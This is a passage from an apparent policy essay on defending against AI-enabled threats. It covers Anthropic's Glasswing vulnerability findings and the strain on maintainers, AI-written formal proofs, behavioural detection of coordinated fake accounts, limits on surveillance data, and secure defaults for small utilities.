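Anthropic's ledger seems to undercount fixes, so VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is too harsh in treating the 217 fixes as a "staggering failure". VulnCheck's own search found 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). But even if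 the true number of fixes were several times higher, most of the reported flaws would still be unfixed.

There are too few people to check and fix what the models find. In October, Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws and its staff had reviewed about 6,000. The new service gives open-source projects free scans, and maintainers can sort the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but moves much of the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers.

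Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Maintainers can't rely on Claude's ratings to decide what to read first. Garrity found Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Since late October, curl has handled less serious reports in public so that more people can help. This seems a reasonable trade, because attackers would gain little from those flaws.

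Large companies cope better. According to Anthropic, one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these examples, but it makes sense that companies with paid security teams would benefit first.

AI can also help prove that a program lacks certain flaws. Ordinary tests run a program on many inputs but may miss the one that crashes it, whereas a *formal proof* covers every input within stated limits, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash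 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment.

Within those limits, even a much better attacking model can't find an input that causes the crash, which is a rare advantage for defenders. But a program that never crashes can still show a file to the wrong person. A proof also wouldn't have stopped the FortiGate attacker, who logged in with working passwords.

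Defenders can run open-source agents too. A utility could use a free testing agent to search its own network for default passwords and forgotten management pages, though somebody would still have to act on the results. A self-hosted agent suits this work because it keeps the results private. Tse and colleagues add that open-weight models can speed up the response to an incident.

In the long run, AI may help defenders more than attackers. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers routinely use models that find vulnerabilities, but warns of a risky period before then. Old equipment that nobody updates will remain at risk longest.

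### Finding fake accounts by what they do

Since a self-hosted model need not label its text, social networks do better to look at how accounts behave. A propaganda campaign uses many accounts to push the same message, so the accounts tend to have things in common. They may share a device or internet connection, have been created in the same week, or post the same links within minutes of each other. A platform can measure how often each pair of accounts acts alike, link the pairs that do so much more than chance would explain, and have staff examine the resulting clusters. The same method applies whether Llama, ChatGPT or people wrote the posts.

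The method can work on a large scale. SynchroTrap, a system that researchers at Duke University and Facebook described in 2014, uncovered more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram in a month. Those accounts were much cruder than the ones a modern agent could run. An agent can easily vary its wording and the time of its posts, but giving each account its own device, connection and months of ordinary activity is harder and more expensive. To avoid detection, an operator could make sure that no two accounts support the same view, but then they would no longer create the impression of a majority. Detection can therefore weaken a campaign even when it misses many accounts.

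Reliable error rates are scarce. Researchers usually test detectors on accounts that platforms have already identified, so a high score may only mean that the detector flags the same accounts as the platform. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues found in 2023 that very simple rules did almost as well as advanced bot detectors on the standard test data, and that detectors trained on those data did poorly on unfamiliar accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, but no large platform seems to publish an error rate for coordinated accounts.

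Even a low error rate can harm many people when fake accounts are a small minority. Suppose 100,000 accounts take part in a political debate and 700 are fake. A detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts would flag 560 fake accounts and 993 genuine ones. Platforms can reduce wrongful flags by requiring several independent signs before they act, but they will then miss more fakes.

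The mistakes would especially harm people who have good reasons to be anonymous or to act together. Dissidents may hide their location and use false names, and union members may all share the same link after a meeting. In 2018 Facebook removed the page for a protest in Washington because a fake account had helped set it up, although real activists were organising the protest too. Platforms can reduce the damage by slowing the spread of suspicious posts while staff investigate, instead of banning accounts immediately, and by offering an appeal that doesn't require a passport.

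Behavioural detection also misses real people who spread a false story willingly, such as the influencers who help CopyCop. Journalists have to check the story itself, and outside researchers need data from the platforms to trace its source. Tracing stories has become harder since X ended free access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some data, but a small newsroom is unlikely to have the time or expertise to use it.

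### Limiting the data that surveillance needs

Companies often hold the data used to surveil a person, rather than the person themselves. Agents have made it easy to link and interpret this data, so the main remaining barrier is getting it. The most dependable protection is for companies not to collect it, because then nobody can buy, steal or demand it from them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Companies that collect less data lose some advertising income, and sometimes records that would help them detect fraud.

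Limits on selling data apply only once the data exists. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the data broker X-Mode from selling sensitive location data, and Congress banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China and Russia. American agencies can still buy some data that they would need a warrant to demand. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up.

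Websites can also restrict scraping, the automatic copying of pages, by limiting how many profiles a visitor can open. This would hinder someone who wanted files on a million people, but it would barely affect a stalker with one victim, who needs only a few searches. Such restrictions also obstruct researchers who study propaganda. Legal limits are hard to enforce abroad. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the web. Clearview, which had no office in the EU, called the fine unenforceable.

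People can delete old posts and keep their accounts separate, but they control only part of what identifies them, because employers publish staff pages and friends post photographs. Masking names gave little protection in Wen and Li's tests, and deleting a page now doesn't remove what a downloaded model has already learned from it.

### Who pays, and who waits longest

A serious objection to all these defences is that the potential victims pay for them, while the people who publish attack tools don't. Protecting one target can also put another at greater risk, because attackers may move on to easier victims, as the FortiGate attacker did. Attackers who fail against a bank with a security team may turn to a town water system run by three people. Small newsrooms can't investigate a network of fake accounts every week, and a person with a stalker may not know which companies hold their address.

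Secure defaults answer part of this objection, because a manufacturer can make one change that protects every customer. A firewall could arrive with its management page closed to the internet and not work until the owner sets up multi-factor login. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, requiring secure default settings and security updates for most connected products, but its main duties start only in December 2027. Neither rule requires a utility to replace an industrial controller that it bought fifteen years ago and expects to use for another ten.

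For equipment like that, small organisations need shared help. CISA has offered water utilities free scans for exposed systems, and a volunteer programme called DEF CON Franklin pairs hackers with small utilities. Volunteers can reach only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. Public funding is also uncertain. In 2025 the federal government stopped funding a centre that shared warnings and security services among states and towns, and many members now have to pay.

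Delaying a release is meant to give some organisations early access to strong models, but so far this has mostly helped those that were already well equipped. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners and expanded in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October Anthropic merged it with another programme to create three levels of access, but experts still considered fixing flaws the bottleneck (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Volunteer maintainers would probably benefit more from a tested fix with each report, or from payment for their time, than from another list of possible flaws. The fix then has to reach the utility. Automatic updates are the easiest way to deliver it to an office computer, but somebody has to test the update before it is installed on a machine that controls a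 pump.

People can also protect themselves through a shared service or an elected body. Under California's Delete Act, a resident can send a single deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The request doesn't cover public records or social media posts, so a determined stalker could still find information there. In Germany, works councils elected by staff have a legal say over technology that can monitor employees, so they can object to an assistant that informs on staff before the employer installs it.
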